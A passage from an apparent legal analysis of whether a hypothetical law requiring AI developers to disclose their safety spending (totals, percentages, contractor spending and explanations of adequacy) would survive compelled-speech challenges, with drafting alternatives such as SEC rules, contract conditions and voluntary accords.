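The AUDIT AI Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced on November 19, 2026, is an example of more conventional investor disclosure about AI. It would require public companies to disclose the joint ventures and debt arrangements behind their AI projects, along with risks such as dependence on a few computing suppliers. One sponsor, Senator Mark Warner, said investors and policymakers deserve to know "where that money is going", according to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026). A safety budget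 would partly answer that question, but the article lists no such item in the bill, which is mainly about financial risk.

A legislature's stated purpose could also weaken the connection. A California State Assembly committee analysis says SB 53 focuses on transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability. If legislators added a spending figure to SB 53 for the same reason, a challenger would call investors' interests an afterthought. The SEC had a similar problem with its conflict minerals rule.

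Anthropic's filings would help most in defending the requirement if it were part of federal securities law and applied only to issuers. In the Fifth Circuit, the buyback ruling would then support applying even the lenient *Zauderer* test, though the D.C. Circuit's conflict minerals ruling would support intermediate scrutiny. The filings would matter less for a state law covering every large developer. Nguyen's reasoning already applies to private companies, so the state would still have to show that safety budgets affect investment decisions, whether or not the developer has public shareholders.

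### A share of research spending

The second clause resembles the North Carolina law in *Riley*, which made charity fundraisers recite a percentage. But the developer's figure would appear on a web page, like a training data summary, and would not interrupt anything the developer wanted to say. The main reason for strict scrutiny in *Riley* is therefore missing, and the clause would probably get the same test as the dollar figure.

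But the Court's complaints about the fundraisers' percentage apply here too. A percentage depends on two numbers, so readers may misinterpret a change in it. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on safety out of a $4 billion research budget, or 5 percent. The next year it raises safety spending to $240 million but doubles its research budget to $8 billion to train a much larger model. The percentage spent on safety falls to 3 percent even though safety spending has grown by a fifth.

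The larger problem is deciding what to count, because some training makes a model both safer and more useful. In one common method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more like the ones they prefer. The trained model may refuse to help make a poison and also follow ordinary instructions better, which customers will pay for. The invented budget below shows how much the safety spending total depends on whether this kind of work is counted.

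| Research spending last year | Amount | Counted if safety must be the main purpose | Counted if safety is one purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | $80 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Research on detecting deception by models | $120 million | $120 million | $120 million |
| Training that makes models both safer and more useful | $600 million | $0 | $600 million |
| All other research and training | $3,200 million | $0 | $0 |
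| **Total** | **$4,000 million** | **$200 million (5 percent)** | **$800 million (20 percent)** |

The developer did the same work and spent the same money in both columns. If the statute allowed it to count half of the training that serves both purposes, the share would be 12.5 percent. Legislators could have good reasons for choosing any of these rules. The strict rule keeps developers from relabeling product work as safety work. The generous rule counts safety work that also improves the product, which may include some of the most effective safety work.

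### Defining safety as a speech problem

Developers who disagree about that training will disagree about the percentage. A challenger could therefore argue that the figure fails the *Zauderer* test's requirement that a compelled disclosure be "purely factual and uncontroversial".

People may also disagree about which harms count. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a spending law used that definition, a developer's reported safety spending could include work to keep its model from helping someone build a chemical weapon, but not work to keep a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal teenager, however much that work cost.

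The choice of definition would favor one side of a dispute over AI policy. Tran describes three camps: people who want rapid development, people who fear catastrophe, and skeptics who think talk of catastrophe distracts from problems such as bias, fraud and disinformation. A definition limited to catastrophe fits the priorities of those who fear it. A broader definition might satisfy the skeptics, but a developer would then have to decide which of its projects fight disinformation. The Ninth Circuit blocked California's content moderation reports because they required companies to make judgments about categories like disinformation.

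The legislature could avoid imposing a definition by letting each developer use its own, as the first clause does. The figure would then reveal the developer's opinion about what safety means, and a challenger could compare it to a platform's count of the posts it considers extremist. That comparison seems weak, because every company decides what to call marketing or research in its accounts, and few readers treat the decision as a political statement. But under this approach, two developers with the same budget, shown in the table, could honestly report $200 million and $800 million.

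A statutory definition solves that problem but requires the developer to report under a view of safety it may reject. The state would answer that readers can see who wrote the definition, much as Koh thought shoppers understand that the government chose the categories on a nutrition label. The developer could also publish its own percentage next to the official one. Judge Randolph's opinion on conflict minerals is the best authority against the state, because he held that a legislature cannot make a loaded phrase factual by defining it. But he was discussing a label that condemned a product, whereas readers of a percentage can decide for themselves whether 5 percent is too little.

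Whether the percentage is factual depends on how the statute defines safety. In the cigarette case, the Fifth Circuit treated a statement as factual if evidence could prove it false. An auditor could check what the developer spent on tests for dangerous abilities, but would have more trouble applying a rule that counts training only if safety was its "main purpose", because the engineers may have wanted a safer model and a better product equally.

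A definition based on results would be harder to defend. If the statute counted only work that "reduces catastrophic risk", a developer would have to claim that particular research works in order to report a figure. Experts disagree about which research works, and the Ninth Circuit has refused to apply the lenient test to warnings about chemicals whose risks scientists dispute.

AI safety is probably not controversial enough by itself to rule out the lenient test. According to Tran, OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53 while Anthropic supported it. But as with the SEC's climate rule, a dispute over whether to have a mandate does not make its contents controversial. The two parties are also not divided over AI safety as they are over abortion. Obernolte is a Republican and Trahan is a Democrat.

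There is a reasonable argument for applying the lenient *Zauderer* test to a dollar figure from the developer's own accounts, and a weaker one for applying it to a percentage based on a disputed definition. The Ninth Circuit might not decide whether *Zauderer* applies to either, since it avoided that question in both the drug pricing and climate cases. In that case, a disputed definition would matter less to the choice of test, unless the judges thought it forced developers to take a political position.

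### Spending by contractors, cloud providers and grantees

The third clause is closest to Scope 3 emissions disclosures, which Nguyen treated as noncommercial because they concern the conduct of outsiders. Suppose a cloud provider spends $500 million a year securing its data centers, and the developer uses 4 percent of the provider's computing capacity but accounts for 10 percent of its revenue. The developer's share of the security spending is $20 million by capacity or $50 million by revenue. The developer may not even know the $500 million total.

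Different companies could also report the same spending. Some cloud providers build frontier models, so a provider might include its security costs in its safety figure while its customers each report a portion of those costs.

A state could argue that a developer has far fewer partners than a manufacturer has suppliers and customers. The developer may rent most of its computing power from two or three companies, and it could require reporting in its contracts with them. The estimates would then be better than most Scope 3 figures. But the provider's spending still would not be part of the developer's operations, and Nguyen objected to that weak connection as well as to the inaccuracy.

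The analogy fails for money the developer itself pays to outsiders. If it pays a testing company $10 million to look for dangerous abilities, it has an invoice for the full amount. If it gives a university $5 million for safety research, it knows the size of the grant even if it can't tell how the money was split between laboratory work and administration. These payments resemble purchased electricity, which falls under Scope 2, and could reasonably go into the first clause's total.

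Existing and proposed AI laws already limit disclosure about outsiders to the developer's own use of them. SB 53's frameworks cover how a developer uses independent evaluators, and the July U.S. House of Representatives bill would have made developers report how far they used third parties to assess a model. The disclosures required by the third clause would count as commercial speech only to the extent that they also concern the developer's own decision to hire someone. A court could separate the developer's payments to outsiders from the rest, as the Ninth Circuit separated the three scopes of emissions, but it would probably apply strict scrutiny to a requirement to report what the outsiders themselves spend.

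### Explaining why the amount is adequate

The fourth clause's explanation requirement at first resembles the mandates on buybacks and drug price increases, where courts treated a company's reasons as facts. A state would argue that a developer explaining its safety budget is likewise only describing a past decision.

But a reason for choosing an amount is different from a reason for thinking it is enough. Suppose a developer limited its safety budget to $200 million because it wanted to release a model before a competitor did. Saying so would truthfully explain its decision, but not why $200 million is adequate. To explain that, the developer would have to say what could go wrong with its models, how likely it is, and how much risk people should accept.

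The July U.S. House of Representatives bill treated safety measures as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each. A developer applying that standard to its budget would have to predict how its models would behave and weigh their benefits against possible deaths. These judgments resemble the forecasts and value judgments in SB 261, which all three judges in the climate case thought California probably could not require. The bill assigned the assessment to licensed outside organizations, so the developer would not have to make that argument about itself.

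The AUDIT AI Act would require a milder kind of explanation. According to Faisal, a company would have to disclose whether its board has a committee devoted exclusively to AI and, if not, explain why. A company might feel accused by this requirement, but it could give the reason it had at the time, such as that its audit committee already handled AI. A duty to explain why the developer chose its safety budget would resemble this requirement and the buyback rule more closely than the fourth clause does.

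The prescribed sentence about the "recommended level" has a different precedent, the phrase "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The word "recommended" expresses a judgment, although a state would say that the sentence is arithmetic because 5 percent is less than 10 percent. Legislators set a benchmark because they think developers should meet it, so a developer that posts the sentence tells its customers that it has fallen short of the government's standard. The developer in the table would fall below the benchmark at 5 percent under one definition of safety spending and clear it at 20 percent under another, so it could have to criticize itself on the basis of a definition it may dispute.

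Government-written warnings can survive a compelled-speech challenge, as the cigarette case shows, but the companies in that case did not dispute the health effects. A state would find it much harder to show that a developer spending 5 percent on safety is more dangerous than one spending 12 percent.

The D.C. Circuit needed only intermediate scrutiny to strike down the conflict minerals phrase, but the Ninth Circuit would more likely apply strict scrutiny to the sentence about safety spending. Nguyen upheld a requirement that companies report their own emissions partly because it did not make them blame themselves, and the safety spending sentence comes close to doing that.

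The state might argue that a developer doesn't have to post the sentence because it can write the explanation instead. That option would help the state only if requiring the explanation were constitutional. Otherwise, the developer would have to choose between two statements that the government probably cannot compel.

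## Whether such a law would survive, and how drafting changes the odds

The hypothetical statute's clauses requiring a report on what outsiders spend and an explanation of why a budget is adequate would probably fail, because a state could not easily satisfy strict scrutiny for either. The clauses requiring a dollar figure and a percentage have better prospects under intermediate scrutiny, but the state would still have to satisfy each step of that test.

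### Customers, investors and catastrophes

A state could say that it wants to inform customers, inform investors or reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

The state's interest in informing customers has the closest precedent. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Oregon drug pricing case, Judge Koh accepted the state's interest in a "fair bargaining process" between drug makers and buyers, particularly because Oregon was itself a large buyer. A state whose agencies buy AI models could make a similar argument.

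The bargaining argument applies less easily to safety spending. A buyer who learns that a $500 drug costs $20 to make can press for a discount, but a hospital can't do much in a negotiation with the fact that a developer spends $200 million a year on safety, though it might choose another supplier or ask harder questions about testing. The state would therefore have to argue that the figure helps customers judge quality. Judge Bernal provisionally accepted a similar argument for training data.

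In the climate and buyback cases, courts have also accepted the interest in informing investors. But it is unclear whether a safety budget helps an investor judge risk at all. The Supreme Court could weaken both interests if it takes the drug makers' petition and rules that correcting an information asymmetry is not enough.

None of the courts in these cases has considered the risk of an AI catastrophe. Judges would almost certainly call preventing one a substantial interest, since the D.C. Circuit accepted the aim of relieving a humanitarian crisis in the Congo and the Ninth Circuit accepted that of reducing emissions. But the conflict minerals phrase failed anyway, because the government could not show that it would help. A state that justifies its law as a way to prevent catastrophe would have to show that disclosing safety spending helps do so, which is harder to prove than a more modest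 benefit.

Openness in general would be the weakest interest for a legislature to assert. California told the Ninth Circuit that its training data law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency to the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Koh upheld Oregon's law partly because the state wanted more than "transparency for its own sake", so a legislature should say who needs the figure and what they would do with it.

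### What the evidence would have to show

Under intermediate scrutiny, a state must show that the harms it describes are real and that its law will "alleviate them to a material degree". Koh took that standard from an earlier Supreme Court case, but she noted that a state may rely on studies from other places, or even on "history, consensus, and simple common sense".

Common sense might be enough if the state only wants to inform people, because a customer who reads the figure learns something new. But if the state wants to prevent catastrophes, it would need evidence that publication puts pressure on developers, that this pressure raises their budgets, and that the extra money pays for work that makes models less dangerous.

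The best evidence in any of these cases is the set of studies on Scope 1 and 2 reporting that Judge Nguyen credited in the climate case. Those studies measured the harm itself, whereas a study of safety budgets would measure only an input to safety. If such a study found that mandatory reporting raised budgets by 8 percent, from $200 million to $216 million, the state would still have to show that the extra $16 million made anyone safer.

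California could not simply cite the emissions studies to defend a law on AI. Nguyen rejected the state's use of them even for Scope 3, because the studies had not covered that kind of report. There also appears to be no earlier law on AI safety spending whose results a state could cite.

A new law might not produce clear evidence either. There are so few frontier developers that one company's decision to train a much larger model could obscure any effect of the law. Reported safety budgets might also rise without any increase in safety work, if developers relabeled ordinary product work as safety.

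A state would therefore do better to defend the law mainly as a way to inform customers and investors. It could cite the risk of a catastrophe to explain why they care about the figure, without promising that publishing it will prevent one.

### A true figure that misleads

A challenger would answer that readers learn little from the figure, or learn something false. Suppose a developer pays human experts $80 million to test its models for dangerous abilities, then automates much of the work the next year and runs the same tests for $30 million. Its reported spending would fall by more than 60 percent with no change in testing. A competitor that overpays for computing power would report higher spending and look more careful than it is.

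This objection is more serious for safety spending than for emissions, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while a dollar of safety spending may buy a great deal or nothing. The Supreme Court made a related point about the fundraisers' percentage in *Riley*. It said the requirement was based on the mistaken premise that a charity gains nothing from money the fundraiser does not pass on. An appeal that also informs people or argues for the cause can benefit the charity.

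The state could reduce the problem by letting developers add comments. Koh thought it mattered that drug makers could tell the public whatever they liked about their prices, and a developer could likewise write that automation had cut its testing costs. Readers who see only a ranking in a news article would miss the comment, but the government would not have written that ranking.

The challenger could also ask why the state wants budgets when it could ask for test results. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of California's frontier AI law would have required developers to publish the results of their risk assessments with each new model. Customers would learn more about a model from those results than from its developer's budget. The state's best reply is that the bill did "not prescribe any particular standards", so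 each developer could describe its work differently, while dollars are at least a common unit. That reply depends on developers counting the same things as safety spending.

### The alternatives a court would raise

Intermediate scrutiny does not require the state to choose the least burdensome measure, but a law can still fail if the state had an obvious alternative. In *Nawg v. Rob Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to California's cancer warning requirement and struck it down as applied to the weedkiller glyphosate, partly because the state had less burdensome ways to spread its own message.

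California could advertise its opinion of glyphosate without anyone's help, but it doesn't know how much a developer spends on safety until the developer reports the figure. Otherwise, the state could only estimate the amount from clues such as job titles and published papers, and the estimate might be wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars. Nguyen did not accept state estimates as a substitute for a company's own Scope 1 and 2 figures, and she would have even less reason to accept them here.

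Voluntary reports are also a poor substitute. California argued in the climate case that they can be selective and inconsistent, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*. Developers have more reason to publish a large safety budget than a small one, so readers would learn least about the companies that worry them most. The argument did not save SB 261 from strict scrutiny, but it should carry more weight under the intermediate test.

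The last alternative is to regulate safety directly, for example by requiring certain tests before a model's release. California tried to do this in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols, outside audits and the ability to shut models down, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, writing that regulation should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A state could cite this history to argue that it needs more information before it can write good safety rules.

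That argument would probably satisfy intermediate scrutiny but probably not strict scrutiny, because a governor's veto does not show that direct rules would fail. SB 261 lost partly because California could have regulated emissions instead, and the duty to explain why a safety budget is adequate would have the same weakness. The state could ask the cloud providers directly about outsiders' spending.

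Cost is a smaller problem. The Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* records that the business groups told the Ninth Circuit California's climate laws were imposing "unrecoverable compliance costs". The court still let Scope 1 and 2 reporting begin. An accountant could produce a safety total from existing records, but the percentage might require researchers to record how they spend their time. If 600 of them took 15 minutes a week to do so, the developer would lose about 7,200 hours a year, which would be irritating but trivial for a company with a $4 billion research budget.

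As the law stood in early December 2026, a requirement to report the dollar figure would more likely than not survive in the Ninth Circuit. A requirement to report the percentage has close to even odds, which depend mostly on how legislators write it.

### Who receives the figure and who publishes it

The hypothetical statute requires developers to post the figures on their own websites. Legislators could instead require developers to file them with a state agency, which would publish them. Koh called Oregon's version of this arrangement "less burdensome" than putting the same facts in a company's advertisements. Filing with an agency would also remove xAI's best argument for distinguishing the Oregon case from its own.

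The public would lose little if the statute ordered the agency to publish each company's figures by a fixed date. Without that order, the agency could delay publication or release only a summary, as the payments rule showed. Suppose four developers each spend $250 million on safety and a fifth spends $10 million. An anonymous summary would report an average of $202 million and hide the company that most needs attention.

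Fully confidential filing is safer still. A regulator could compare budgets, ask questions and collect several years of data before anyone decided whether to publish. But the state could not defend the law as a way to inform customers or investors, because they would not see the figures. It would have to argue that the regulator needs the figures to supervise developers, which would be hard to show if the regulator had no power over safety.

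Keeping reports confidential does not save a requirement to state opinions either. As Koh noted, the Ninth Circuit has rejected the argument that the First Amendment is "wholly inapplicable" to reports companies make to the government. The court applied strict scrutiny to California's content moderation reports even though platforms sent them to the attorney general.

Koh also gave an example that a state could use to defend reports on spending. Charities must file the Internal Revenue Service's Form 990, a public document that lists their revenue, spending and highest-paid employees. She thought it would be indefensible to apply strict scrutiny to this form merely because charities are not commercial. A challenger could reply that charities accept the form in return for their tax exemption, which a developer does not get.

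### What the developer has to say

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to connect disclosures to AI products where possible, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. The fourth clause conflicts with this advice. If legislators dropped the clause, developers would no longer have to give the public an explanation, but they could still offer one voluntarily.

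If legislators insist on an explanation, they could copy the rules on executive pay. Koh pointed out that public companies already have to describe what their pay programs are "designed to reward". A similar rule would require AI developers to explain what their safety budget was designed to achieve, which is a question about a past decision. They would not have to say whether the budget is large enough.

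Connecting the figure to products is harder. A statute could require developers to report safety spending for each model they release, which would make the requirement more like Oregon's drug-by-drug reporting. But developers use the same research for multiple models, so they would have to divide its cost among them, and the resulting figures might be less reliable than one company-wide total.

The state could fix the percentage more simply by requiring two totals, one for safety and one for all research, and letting readers do the division. They would get the same information, and developers would not have to publish an official ratio that looks like a grade.

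Letting each developer define safety for itself would keep the government's views out of the report, but would make it easy to inflate the total and hard to compare companies. Legislators could limit these problems by requiring a developer to keep the same definition every year, or to recalculate earlier figures if it changes the definition. Requiring the developer to publish its definition would be risky, because California's content moderation law failed partly for making platforms say how they defined terms such as hate speech. A list of the teams and contracts that the developer counted would give readers much of the same information without requiring it to explain its views on safety.

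A third option is to leave the word "safety" out of the required figures and ask about particular expenses:

- payments to outside testers;
- the cost of the teams that test for dangerous abilities;
- the cost of protecting unreleased models from theft.

An auditor could check all of these, and two developers would probably count them similarly. The list would miss a lot, including most research on why models misbehave, and developers might shift money toward the items on it. Still, this is the version a state could most easily defend as purely factual.

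### Trade secrets

A total budget reveals little to a competitor, but a breakdown might reveal which research a developer considers promising. A trade secret exemption would protect the state mainly against a takings claim under the Fifth Amendment. It would help less against a speech claim, since Koh wrote that the drug makers had cited no authority for considering confidentiality under the First Amendment.

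The exemption could also make the law ineffective, as Oregon's experience suggests, because developers would have an incentive to mark everything as secret. The July 2025 version of SB 53 offers a better model. It allowed redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but a developer had to describe and justify each one and keep the unredacted document for five years. A spending law could apply the same rules to the breakdown and forbid redacting the total.

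This part of the law may change soon. *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026) describes the drug makers' petition as a test of how far states may compel such disclosures across regulated industries.

### Findings and severability

Legislators often begin a statute with findings, which state the facts they relied on and their purpose. Oregon's legislators wrote in their drug law that it would help buyers negotiate discounts, and Koh quoted that passage when she explained why the reports were commercial speech. Legislators drafting a spending law could state in the findings that customers compare developers on safety but can't see the developers' budgets, and cite testimony from customers.

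Findings can't supply missing evidence, and they can cause trouble if they conflict with what officials said earlier. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* (2025) argued that California had disclaimed the aim of reducing emissions. Nguyen accepted that aim anyway for Scopes 1 and 2, but a consistent record would have avoided the argument. Findings that accuse developers of recklessness would do more harm, because a challenger could quote them as proof that the state wanted to shame companies rather than inform buyers.

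Adding a severability clause has little downside. Legislators use it to state that they want the rest of the law to stand if a court strikes down a part of it. The clause works best when the parts are separate, like the three scopes in SB 253, rather than combined in a single report, as in SB 261. A spending law should therefore put each figure in its own section, with its own deadline and definitions.

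Severability is not a good reason to include a doubtful clause. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute can create a precedent that makes better ones harder to defend. A ruling against the fourth clause might include broad statements about AI safety as a political subject, which the next challenger would quote against a requirement to report a plain dollar figure.

### A statute, an SEC rule, a contract or a promise

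A state statute is only one way to get the figure. The table compares it with the main alternatives.

| Route | Which developers it reaches | Main legal risk | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State statute | Public and private developers that do business in the state | A speech claim, or a federal law that overrides it | The legislature, Congress or a court |
| SEC rule | Issuers only | A speech claim, or a finding that the SEC reasoned badly | The SEC, Congress or a court |
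| Condition of a government contract | Developers that want the contract | The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions | The agency, or a developer that walks away |
| Voluntary accord | Developers that join | Little, unless officials coerced them | Any developer that leaves |

The state route has the widest reach, but states might adopt different definitions of safety spending. A developer could then have to report $200 million in California and $800 million in New York for the same year's work, which would confuse the readers the laws were supposed to help.

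An SEC rule would produce one national figure and have the strongest link to a transaction, because people buy issuers' shares. But it would be the easiest to overturn. The agency would have to justify the rule's costs and benefits with evidence it may not have, and the current commission has said it should not collect information for political purposes. Congress could avoid most of these problems by writing the requirement into a statute and leaving the SEC only to collect the reports. Challengers would still have a speech claim, and its strength would depend on where they sued, since the Fifth Circuit has been more lenient toward disclosure mandates than the D.C. Circuit.

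### What the government can ask of its suppliers

The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits the terms the government can attach to a contract, even though no developer has a right to one. Under this doctrine, the government may not use a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if it could have refused the benefit altogether.

*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) is a leading case on compelled speech. Congress had offered money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad, but only to groups that adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that the policy would alienate the people they were trying to help, and the Supreme Court struck down the condition as applied to them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what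 recipients say outside the program.

That line is fairly easy to apply to AI. An agency buying a medical chatbot could ask the developer what it spent on testing that chatbot, because the answer concerns the product it is buying. It could probably also ask why the developer thinks the testing was sufficient, since suppliers routinely defend their products to customers. This may be the one setting where the government could demand the explanation in the fourth clause. The agency could not safely require the developer to post on its public website the sentence about falling below the "recommended level", because that would control what the company tells everyone else.

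A company-wide budget falls in between. It covers models the agency will never buy, but disclosing it means stating a fact rather than making a pledge. *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006) helps the government here. The case concerned law schools that had to admit military recruiters or lose federal funds, and the Supreme Court held that a condition is valid if the government could have imposed the same requirement directly. So if a statute could compel the dollar figure, a contract could too. The contract route matters more if courts reject the statute, because an agency could still ask for figures about its own purchases.

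A voluntary accord avoids the problem as long as developers join it freely, because a developer that freely promises to publish a figure has not been compelled to speak. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A developer that signed an accord under threat of losing its contracts could argue that officials may not coerce companies into speaking either.

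An accord could also affect a later mandate. If developers published comparable budgets for several years, legislators would have evidence of how informative the figures are and whether publishing them changes spending. But a successful accord would also help challengers, who could argue that the state was already getting the information without compelling anyone.
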